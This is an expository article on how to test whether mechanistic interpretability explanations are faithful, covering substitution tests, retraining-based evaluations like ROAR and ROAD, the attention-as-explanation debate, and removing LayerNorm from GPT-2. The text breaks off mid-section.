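# Post-Hoc Substitution and Co-Trained Constraints as Tests of a Faithful Interpretation

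## The two tests and what each can show

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Nobody writes the procedure the network follows. Training adjusts its weights, a very long list of numbers, until the network performs well, and researchers have to work backwards from the weights to learn what they do. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide this work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. A description remains a hypothesis until it is validated. Sharkey and colleagues think researchers have too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions, and they cite several convincing interpretations that later proved false.

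Many interpretations claim that a complicated-looking part of a network works in a simpler way. One can check this by replacing that part with a simpler one and seeing whether the network still works. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Cammarata and colleagues did this in 2020 when they replaced parts of a curve detector in an image network with simple handcrafted ones. In a *substitution test*, the experimenter puts an easier-to-read component (the *simplified part*) into the trained network that the interpretation claims to describe (the *target network*), leaves all other weights as they are, and measures the change in behaviour.

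A *co-trained constraint* uses the same simplified part, but imposes it while the network's own weights are still changing, either in training from scratch or in retraining from an existing network. The experimenter then measures how well the resulting network does the task. This is easy to confuse with a substitution test because both end in a score for a network with a simpler part inside it. But only the substitution test keeps the rest of the target network, because training under the constraint produces a new network.

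### Transformers, superposition and sparse stand-ins

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running vector for each token is called the *residual stream*. Attention layers move information between tokens, and attention weights set how much each position contributes. An *MLP layer* works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Normalisation steps rescale the stream to a standard size along the way. A final matrix converts the stream into a score for every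 token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

Neurons would be the natural units for a description, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two concepts, each present independently with a small probability p, share a single number h, the first concept's value minus the second's. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first concept and a negative h as the second is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01 it recovers about 99% of each concept's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the concepts are.

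A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a learned dictionary meant to undo superposition by rebuilding an activation vector from a few active features. Given a vector h, it computes feature activations z = σ(Uh + b), where σ sets most of them to zero, and then a reconstruction Dz + c. There are usually far more features than dimensions in h, and training rewards accurate reconstruction with few features active at once. A *transcoder* has the same form but predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Transcoders of this kind date from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which reported training them on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), features can write to the outputs of their own MLP layer and all later ones. Replacing all of the target network's MLP layers with transcoders produces a *replacement model*.

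### How to measure what breaks

Any faithfulness score depends on choices that usually aren't clear from its name. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reduces a broad class of these scores to three choices: what the experimenter compares, how each comparison counts, and how the results combine into one number. The common measures differ mostly in the first choice.

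*Cross-entropy loss* compares the network's predictions with the actual text. It is the average, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. The loss is 0.69 nats when the right token gets a probability of one half, and 2.30 nats when it gets one tenth. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats, the right token gets, in the geometric mean, about 10% less probability than before. Even small reductions in loss take a lot of training. When researchers put an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, according to Sharkey and colleagues, the loss rose to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

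*KL divergence* compares the altered network's predictions with the target network's, without using the text's actual next token. If p is the target's probability for each possible next token and q is the altered network's, the divergence is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. KL divergence suits a question about the target network better than loss does, because an altered network can improve on some tokens and get worse on others, keeping the same average loss even though its predictions have changed considerably.

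A third measure, the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), compares outputs only at the layer. It is the squared error of the simplified part's output divided by the variance of the real layer's output. Zero means a perfect copy, one means no better than always giving the average, and values above one are possible. FVU weights every direction in the output by how much it varies, whether or not later layers use it.

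In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. The raw result was poor, with high KL divergence and an FVU above one. After they trained one linear map to correct the pruned output, KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but FVU stayed well above theirs. They interpret this to mean that part of what transcoders capture has no bearing on the network's behaviour. Shi and colleagues report a case from Braun and colleagues that supports the same interpretation. An SAE used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although swapping in values from other inputs along that direction barely changed the output after the first token. A dictionary whose training also took account of the network's output and later activations used two features for that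 cluster.

*Ablation* means switching a component off, by setting it to zero or to its average value. It is a test in itself, and it also sets the zero point for "loss recovered", a score researchers often report. Loss recovered is the share of the damage from ablation that a simplified part avoids, so it depends on the choice of ablation. Suppose the target network has a loss of 3.0 and the substituted network has a loss of 3.2. If setting the component to zero raises the loss to 5.0, the simplified part recovers 90% of the loss. If setting it to its average raises the loss to only 4.0, the same part recovers 80%. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two conventions.

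All of these measures describe a network running undisturbed. In a *perturbation test*, the experimenter makes the same internal change in the target and the simplified network and compares the effects. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Circuit Tracing* on a version of their replacement model fitted to one prompt at a time. One layer after the change, the effects in the two networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. A related check compares Jacobians, the tables of how much each output of a layer changes for a tiny change in each input. This amounts to a perturbation test with very small changes.

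### Same outputs, same steps

Perturbation tests exist because "faithful" can mean two things. A simplified network has *output faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the target network. It has *mechanistic faithfulness* if it reaches them by the same internal steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list and the list does not reveal which one ran. Olah thinks researchers, himself included, underrated this problem when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models what a network represents, so an awkward choice of features makes the analysis harder but not wrong. A transcoder models a computation, and it can have readable features and low error while computing differently from the target network.

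Olah also gives a reason for some confidence. If two sorting algorithms must have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. A transcoder for a single layer has to match the network after a single step, so it has limited room to compute the result differently. By the same argument, a simplified part that spans many layers and only has to match at the end has a lot of room to do so.

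*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as faithful over a set of data to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer come close to the network's own. Ameisen and colleagues instead define mechanistic faithfulness by responses to perturbation, and their method shows why agreement on activations may not be enough. For a fixed prompt, they add the replacement model's errors back in as constants. This makes its activations and outputs exactly equal to the target network's, but they note that it does not guarantee the same mechanism. Shi and colleagues propose a six-step scale of claims, in which preserving the network's behaviour after a replacement is the fourth step. Mechanistic faithfulness is the sixth, and requires correct predictions about changes that were not used to fit the explanation.

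The distinction matters more for some purposes than for others. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, one participant pointed out that two networks could multiply perfectly on every input, including unfamiliar ones, even if one used repeated addition and the other used the school method. On that view, faithfulness requires more than correct prediction. Another participant cared about unfaithful circuits only where they give wrong predictions on *off-distribution inputs*, meaning inputs or internal states unlike those seen in training. That standard may be enough for someone who wants to know how a safety-tested network will behave in new circumstances, but it still requires more than agreement on the training data.

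Descriptions in words are also difficult to test because part of a description may not affect the result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that an internal state occurs on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. A second network rebuilds the state from the sentence. If the first half of the sentence is enough to rebuild the state, the second half can be removed or false with little effect on the score.

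### The tests in symbols

Write f(x; θ) for the output of the target network, with weights θ, on input x. Write f(x; θ, g) for the output once a simplified part g has taken the place of the original component. The experimenter chooses g from some class of simple functions, and d is a distance between outputs, for instance KL divergence. With E for the average over inputs, the substitution test is:

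minimise over g:  E[ d( f(x; θ, g), f(x; θ) ) ]

With y for the right answer and L for the loss on the task, the co-trained constraint is:

minimise over θ′ and g:  E[ L( f(x; θ′, g), y ) ]

The target's weights θ appear twice in the first expression, as the surroundings of g and as the source of the outputs that g has to preserve. They do not appear in the second expression, and can influence its result only if training starts from θ′ = θ. A low loss in the second expression means that *some* network with this kind of simple part can do the task, but does not show that the target is such a network.

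A high loss can be more informative. If the description were exactly true, θ with the right g would already do the task as well as the target network, and the best θ′ could not be worse than θ. A co-trained network that does much worse than the target is therefore evidence against the description, provided that training found weights close to the best available. That is a substantial assumption, since constrained networks are often hard to train. Even with perfect training, a low loss could not confirm the description of the target network, although a high loss could refute it.

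The substitution test also has a loophole in the choice of g. Researchers usually fit the simplified part to a layer's output and measure the effect on the whole network afterwards, sometimes with a learned correction like the linear map of Shabalin and Piotrowski. They rarely optimise the first expression directly. The more freedom g has, the less we can learn from its success about the particular simple mechanism it was supposed to represent.

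*Adaptation* covers a range of procedures between the two tests. The experimenter inserts g into the target network and then briefly trains the surrounding weights. θ′ is still close to θ after a few steps but may be far from it after many, so a result means little unless the experimenter also reports the amount of training and describes what changed.

Another reason to co-train is unrelated to testing descriptions. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that explanations made after training describe a network that was never required to make such explanations valid, so they build in the interpretable structure from the start. Their claim is about the network they trained, so the absence of θ doesn't weaken it. The absence becomes a problem when this kind of result is used as evidence about a different, existing network.

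### Two inputs that always agree

A network with two weights can show how a false description can pass a test. Suppose the inputs x1 and x2 are always equal, both +1 or both −1 with equal probability, and the correct output is their shared value. The network computes w1·x1 + w2·x2. After training, w1 = 0 and w2 = 1, so it outputs x2. The description "this network reads x1" is therefore false, and a good test should reject it.

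If the network used only x1, as described, removing x2 would change nothing. But setting x2 to its average, zero, makes the network output 0 every time. The right answer is +1 or −1, so the mean squared error is 1, as large as if the network had learned nothing. The test therefore correctly shows that the description is wrong.

Next, we remove x2 and retrain. The weight w1 climbs from 0 to 1, and the new network outputs x1. Since x1 equals x2, the error is 0 and the description passes the test. Although false of the original network, the description is true of the retrained one, which uses x1 because it is the only input left.

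Adaptation can produce any result in between. With gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, the distance of w1 from 1 shrinks by a fifth at every step, and the error falls from 1 to 0.64 after one step, 0.11 after five and 0.01 after ten. An experimenter who stops early will therefore reject a description that they would have accepted a few steps later.

The two tests disagree because the inputs are redundant. If x1 and x2 had been independent, with x2 the right answer, x1 would have been useless for the task, and retraining without x2 would have left the error at 1, the same as deletion. Statisticians met this problem earlier, when measuring how important an input is to a prediction. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) compares scrambling an input in a fixed model with dropping it and training a new model. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine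 learning* (2023) stresses that scrambling and exclusion measure different quantities, though they may in some cases lead to similar conclusions when the inputs are independent. The choice depends on what one wants to know, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) names the alternatives. An applicant who asks why a model made its prediction needs an answer that is true to the model, while a biologist searching for the genes behind a disease needs one that is true to the data and would welcome the finding that x1 alone is enough.

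A false description can also pass a substitution test. If the rule "output x1" replaces the whole network, it matches the target on all the training data, so the error is 0. Matching activations does not help either, because the network has no stage between input and output. On these data, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition would count the description as faithful. Only a change of data shows that the description is false. If the inputs are made independent, the rule and the target disagree half the time. They differ by 2 when they disagree, a squared difference of 4, so the mean squared error is 2. A rule that always outputs 0 would score 1. A perturbation test is more direct, since flipping x2 alone changes the target's output by 2 but leaves the substitute's output unchanged.

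The title of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* states an objection to this remedy. Inputs that disagree never occurred in training, so a test that depends on them measures how the network extrapolates. This hardly matters for a network with two weights, because the same formula holds everywhere. But a large network may handle impossible inputs in a way unrelated to how it handles real ones, and then a mismatch on the impossible inputs is weak evidence against a description of how the network normally works.

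### Twelve layers, each slightly off

Substitution can also fail a description that is nearly right. Suppose twelve layers in a chain each pass a signal to the next, and each layer's description is correct except that its output is 10% too small. Replacing one layer with its description preserves 90% of the signal and gives an FVU of 0.01, so each description looks excellent when tested alone. Replacing all twelve at once preserves 0.9^12, or about 28%, of the signal, and the FVU at the end of the chain is about 0.51.

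A transformer tolerates errors better than this chain in some ways. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so part of the signal bypasses the layer. If every layer doubled the stream, for example, a 10% shortfall in what each one adds would leave 54% of the signal after twelve layers instead of 28%. Normalisation would remove a uniform shrinkage altogether. But real simplified parts also make errors in direction, which rescaling can't correct, and they receive inputs that weren't in their training data. Ameisen and colleagues note that they trained their transcoders on activations from the target network, whereas in the full replacement model each transcoder receives the output of other transcoders, including their errors.

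In the twelve-layer chain, a little retraining repairs the damage. It has to learn only a single number, a factor of about 3.5 at the end, and everything the descriptions got right stays in place. The scores follow the same pattern as in the two-input example, bad with fixed weights and good after training, but the weights changed differently. Retraining amplified a mechanism that already existed in the chain, while in the two-input example it built a connection to x1 that the target network never had.

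## Deleting inputs or changing attention weights, with and without retraining

Two disputes from 2018 and 2019, before transcoders existed, contain most of the arguments about fixed and retrained networks. One was about which pixels or words a network relies on, and the other was about whether attention weights explain a prediction. Both began with older networks, namely image classifiers and recurrent text classifiers, and researchers still disagree about both questions.

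### Deleting the inputs that supposedly matter

An importance score measures how much each pixel or word contributed to a prediction. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in the pixel. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. These methods rank pixels differently, and there is no known correct ranking to compare them with. The obvious check is to delete the top-ranked pixels and see how far the network's accuracy falls. Like a substitution test, this does not change the trained weights.

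The objection is that the network wasn't trained on images with holes in them, so its accuracy may fall because the deleted pixels mattered or because the damaged images are unlike its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be. When they deleted 90% of the pixels at random from images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the accuracy of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information remained in the pixels that weren't deleted.

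They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which works as follows:

1. Train a network, and use the importance method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in each image with the dataset's average colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

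Hooker and colleagues did this for 18 importance methods on ImageNet and two smaller datasets of food and bird photographs, training five networks for each condition. As controls they used a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network at all. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and deletes the rest. These are some of the ImageNet accuracies after retraining, in per cent:

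| Ranking | Top 90% deleted (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 53.4 |

The results in the first column received more attention than those in the second. Deleting the pixels that the gradient or integrated gradients ranked highest did less harm than deleting pixels at random. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, did much better than chance. The second column nearly reverses this order, with integrated gradients beating the random ranking and VarGrad coming last. Hooker and colleagues considered the reverse test weak because most methods scored within a narrow range.

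They also defended retraining with an artificial example, which I think supports the other side as well.

In one synthetic dataset, only four of the sixteen inputs carry any signal about the right answer. The worst possible ranking puts the twelve inputs without signal first. With fixed weights, accuracy fell quickly as these inputs were deleted, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative inputs began to be deleted. But all sixteen inputs also share a random disturbance about ten times larger than the signal, and a fitted linear model will generally use the twelve inputs without signal to estimate this disturbance and subtract it. The original model therefore did depend on them, as the test with fixed weights indicated. Retraining showed that a model can do the task without them.

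### What retraining hides

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the network they scored was not the one that produced the ranking. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that results obtained after retraining no longer support conclusions about the network actually in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, adds that retraining does not directly assess the explanation of any particular prediction.

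As with a co-trained constraint, a bad result is evidence about the original network. If accuracy drops after retraining, the original probably used the deleted pixels. If accuracy holds up, the original may have ignored those pixels, or it may have relied on them while other pixels carried the same information, as in the two-input example. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy, which is why a network can lose only 13 percentage points of accuracy when 90% of the pixels are deleted. One remedy is to recompute the importance scores after each round of deletion and retraining, so that a redundant input can rise in the ranking once the input it duplicates has been deleted.

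Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of the worse-than-random result to negative scores. Suppose wheels are evidence for both "car" and "truck", but more for "truck". In a picture of a car, wheels may get a negative score because they make "truck" more likely. Deleting the highest-scoring inputs first then removes wheels from the truck pictures but leaves them in the car pictures. Wheels become a more reliable sign of "car" for the retrained network than they were before. This explanation fits a smaller finding by Hooker and colleagues that squaring the scores, which discards their sign, made the basic methods slightly better than random.

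When a network is retrained after deletion, the shape of the hole can reveal the correct answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good importance method marks the object, so deletion leaves a hole on that side. The retrained network can use the hole to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score. To measure this effect in practice, they trained a classifier on only the deletion masks, with no pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With one method's masks, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images.

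ROAD ("remove and debias"), their replacement for ROAR, makes deleted pixels hard to see by filling each one with a weighted average of its neighbours (one sixth for each direct neighbour and one twelfth for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. With a fixed fill colour, ranking the eight methods by deleting the most important pixels first had almost no correlation with ranking them by deleting the least important first (−0.01, with retraining). With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.61.

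The filling also made retraining matter much less. When the most important pixels were deleted first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Their result suggests that much of the earlier disagreement between fixed and retrained networks came from the crude way of deleting pixels. It doesn't show which test is right, because two procedures can agree on a ranking and share a bias.

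Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias. They blurred finished importance maps without using the network or the image. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. This seems to be because deleting one compact region destroys more of a picture than deleting scattered pixels. When they deleted 90% of each bird photograph, the retrained network reached 62% accuracy if the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 5% if they formed one randomly placed block. Neither deletion pattern depended on what the network uses. The greater damage from compact deletions probably also helps explain the reversal in the ImageNet table, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects.

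Researchers still use the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls retraining computationally demanding but counts it among the more defensible criteria, because it controls for the model's unfamiliarity with damaged inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supports a new method with a low ROAR accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 30% with half the pixels deleted. Given the blurring result, that evidence is weak without a check on the shape of the deleted regions. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that scores, including those from ROAD, vary considerably with the model, the dataset and even the length of training.

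Cai and colleagues propose a compromise, which is a form of adaptation. They keep the top-ranked pixels, freeze the original network's hidden layers and retrain only its final classification layer. This is about a hundred times faster than full retraining and preserves most of the network under study. On three small datasets, integrated gradients ranked best, as its theory predicts. But they judged their test partly by whether it produced the expected order, so the agreement gives limited support to both the test and the theory. On ImageNet, integrated gradients did little better than chance for a transformer called SwinT, and Cai and colleagues suspect a fault in the method there.

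### Networks that expect missing inputs

Another approach is to train the network to handle missing inputs before testing it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did this with RoBERTa, a language model originally trained to fill in hidden words. That original training hides only about 15% of the words, while a deletion test may hide any share up to all of them. So when they trained RoBERTa for a classification task, they left half of each batch of texts intact and hid a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. They call the result a faithfulness measurable model. It doesn't need retraining for each importance method, because its training already included texts with missing words.

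On 16 datasets, training with masking caused no overall loss of accuracy on intact text, though it took roughly twice as long. With every word hidden, ordinarily trained models did worse than always guessing the most common class, a clear sign that the masking itself disrupted their predictions. The models trained with masking did as well as that guess. Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to compare the networks' internal activations on masked and familiar text, and only the models trained with masking consistently passed.

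They then hid the most important words in steps, recomputing the scores each time, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from hiding random words. On a scale where 0 means no better than random and 100 is the ideal for a ranking that ignores sign, integrated gradients without signs scored 45 on a film-review task, compared with 33 under ROAR with recomputed scores. They warn that the comparison is imperfect because the two figures come from different models. Methods that themselves work by hiding words usually did best.

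This removes the objection about a proxy if people go on to use the specially trained network. The objection still applies to an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, because training with random gaps tends to make a network spread its reliance over redundant words. In the two-input example, this training would move weight from x2 to x1 until both counted equally.

In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) start from an existing network and try to change it little. Their method, DiET (distractor erasure tuning), alternates between two steps. First it searches for the smallest set of pixels in each image that leaves the network's output nearly unchanged when a uniform colour replaces the rest. Then it adjusts the network's weights so that its outputs on the reduced images match its outputs on the full ones. A second term in the loss keeps the outputs on full images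 close to the original network's. The set of pixels shrinks gradually over several rounds.

They tried this on three image tasks: handwritten digits on cluttered backgrounds, chest X-rays and hair colour in portraits. The adjusted networks gave the same answer as the originals on 99.6%, 100% and 99.5% of full images, respectively. Given only the reduced images, they matched the originals' full-image answers in 98.7%, 100% and 97.5% of cases.

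These figures measure output faithfulness. A network could agree with the original on every image and still have learned to rely on fewer pixels, as it was trained to do. The X-ray task offers better evidence, because Bhalla and colleagues had added a faint patch of noise to all the healthy images. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so they knew it relied on the patch. The pixels DiET selected had an overlap score of 0.82 with the patch, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.53 for the best competing method. They also tested DiET's rankings on the original networks, where they generally did better than gradient-based rankings. Unlike the agreement figures, this result supports a claim about the original networks.

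### Changing the attention weights

The dispute over attention was about models simpler than transformers. In these models, a recurrent network called an LSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. An attention layer gives each vector a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the prediction depends on the weighted average. Many researchers displayed these weights as a heatmap over the text and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

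Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They kept the trained network and its word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one experiment they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In another they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical sets and at most about 0.69.

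For many texts they found weights close to that maximum. One negative film review had its attention on the word "waste", and the network gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive. Moving the attention to "was" left the probability at 0.01. Shuffling the weights of that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. In hospital records, however, changing the attention did alter the prediction for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in those records are decisive.

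Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradient-based importance. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 for the LSTM but about 0.65 for a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention. They suggest that an LSTM's vector for one word can contain information about all the others, which would explain why moving the weights often changes the output little.

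Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no actual model had produced these alternative weights. The network computes its attention from the text, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and chose new weights separately for each text. For an average IMDb review of 179 words, they could adjust 179 weights while preserving only a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

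The first objection is weaker here than it was for deleted pixels. When unfamiliar inputs make a network fail, one can mistake the failure for evidence that the deleted pixels were important. Here, the unfamiliar attention weights mostly caused no failure. The experiment shows that the fixed network's output often depends little on where the attention goes, but not that any trained network would attend to "was" across a whole dataset and still predict well.

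To find out, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the models, first with uniform attention, which gives every word the same weight. They then trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original's predictions while its attention weights moved as far as possible from the original's. Its loss was the difference in predictions minus λ times the divergence between the two sets of attention weights, so λ set how strongly the loss favored divergence. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. For the adversaries, it shows the best-scoring ones whose attention had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original's above 0.4.

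| Task | Learned attention | Uniform, retrained | Adversary, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | not run |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | not run |

Uniform attention barely reduced performance on the two news tasks, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The experiment doesn't fully support that remark, since the original network may have used its attention anyway. The drop in performance on the diabetes task is more informative, and suggests that the original network's attention did matter there.

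The adversarial experiments confirmed part of Jain and Wallace's claim, since whole models with very different attention can make nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should concern anyone who wants one true explanation from attention. They also found that the earlier search, which used separate weights for every text, had exaggerated how freely attention can change. As a further control, they trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points. Attention hardly varied between these models on the short film reviews, but it varied considerably for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial differences for those patients less surprising.

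In their last experiment, they tested whether the original attention weights contain anything useful. They trained a simple model that processes each word in isolation, using either attention weights it learned itself or weights imposed from outside. On IMDb it scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with its own learned weights, 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and only 0.700 with an adversary's. The pattern was similar on the other tasks except anaemia, where the adversary's weights did as well as the LSTM's. So the LSTM's attention usually picks out words that matter for the task, but training a second model with those weights can't show whether the LSTM's own prediction depended on them.

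Later work qualified the adversarial result. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that one can't tell whether very different attention is deceptive or another good explanation without knowing which explanations are plausible for the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training did not produce different attention on question answering and sentence inference. Jain and Wallace had hoped for attention designed to select only a few inputs, and later work returned to this idea by training models further to make their attention sparse.

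By 2026 much of the research had moved from reading attention weights to intervening on them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites the dispute as one reason for this shift. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes attention's explanatory role as contested, and notes that the earlier studies mostly used classifiers. In experiments on GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 and OPT, it first confirms that an intervention has redistributed 16–24% of the attention, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

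The milder view has lasted in applied work. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, describes a consensus that attention maps give an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) takes the same position for a model that predicts which laws apply to a case, and supports it by removing the sentences that receive the most attention and checking whether the prediction changes. As in other deletion tests, a changed prediction may be partly due to the gaps left in the text.

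## Replacing layer normalisation in GPT-2 with a fixed scale

Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform attention uses a constant where a network normally computes new values for each text. Researchers have done the same with layer normalisation in GPT-2, a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. This substitution ruins the models' performance if the other weights stay fixed, but a little fine-tuning (further training of an existing network) restores almost all of it.

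### What layer normalisation computes

GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each attention layer, before each MLP layer, and once more before the final matrix that produces the token scores. The smallest model has 25 of these steps. For a vector x with H entries, the formula is:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

μ = (1/H) Σ xₕ,  σ = √( (1/H) Σ (xₕ − μ)² )

Here μ is the average of the entries, σ is their standard deviation, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The learned vectors γ and β are the same for every input. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β are simple enough to merge into the neighbouring weight matrices, but dividing by σ is not, because σ depends on the vector being normalised. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the mean subtraction but keeps the division.

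This division makes it hard to say what any one component contributes. Suppose the stream has only two entries, (3, 4), normalisation divides by the vector's length, and the score of some token is the second entry of the result. The length is 5, so the score is 0.8. Now suppose that one attention head wrote only the 3. Without that head, the stream is (0, 4), the length is 4 and the score is 1. The head therefore lowered the score by 0.2, even though it wrote nothing to the second entry. In a real transformer, almost every component affects almost every later one in this way.

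Researchers usually get around the problem by freezing σ. Some hold it at the value it had on the input they are studying, as in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which leaves the output on that input unchanged. A bolder simplification replaces σ with a single average, σ̄, for all inputs:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

Replacing the standard deviation σ with a fixed value amounts to claiming that the network doesn't need the variation in σ. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, had some reason to expect this to work, since σ varies little from one text to another. However, σ tends to be much larger at the first token of a text and at the marker that separates documents.

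### Freezing every scale at once

GPT-2 Small fails the substitution test. Heimersheim states that it "absolutely does not work" with constant scales and no fine-tuning. Even with fine-tuning, freezing all the scales at once either left the loss far above 20 nats or caused numerical failure. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats.

Part of the explanation is that GPT-2's layers were trained on normalised inputs. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that an entry of the stream can therefore grow very large without much changing what the next layer computes. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at one early layer, close to ten times the length of other tokens' vectors. A fixed scale that suits ordinary tokens would leave this vector several times larger than the inputs later layers normally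 receive. Those layers would then add their outputs to the stream, which could make the mismatch worse.

The substitution may therefore have failed because the network uses the variation in σ to compute something, or merely because its weights depend on inputs having a standard size. In the second case the description is nearly right, as in the twelve-layer chain. The loss after substitution isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

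### Removing one block at a time

Heimersheim's procedure replaces the scales gradually, with training in between. The normalisation before attention counts as two parts, because freezing it for the values (the information that attention moves) caused more trouble than freezing it for the queries and keys (which set the attention weights). The best run went as follows:

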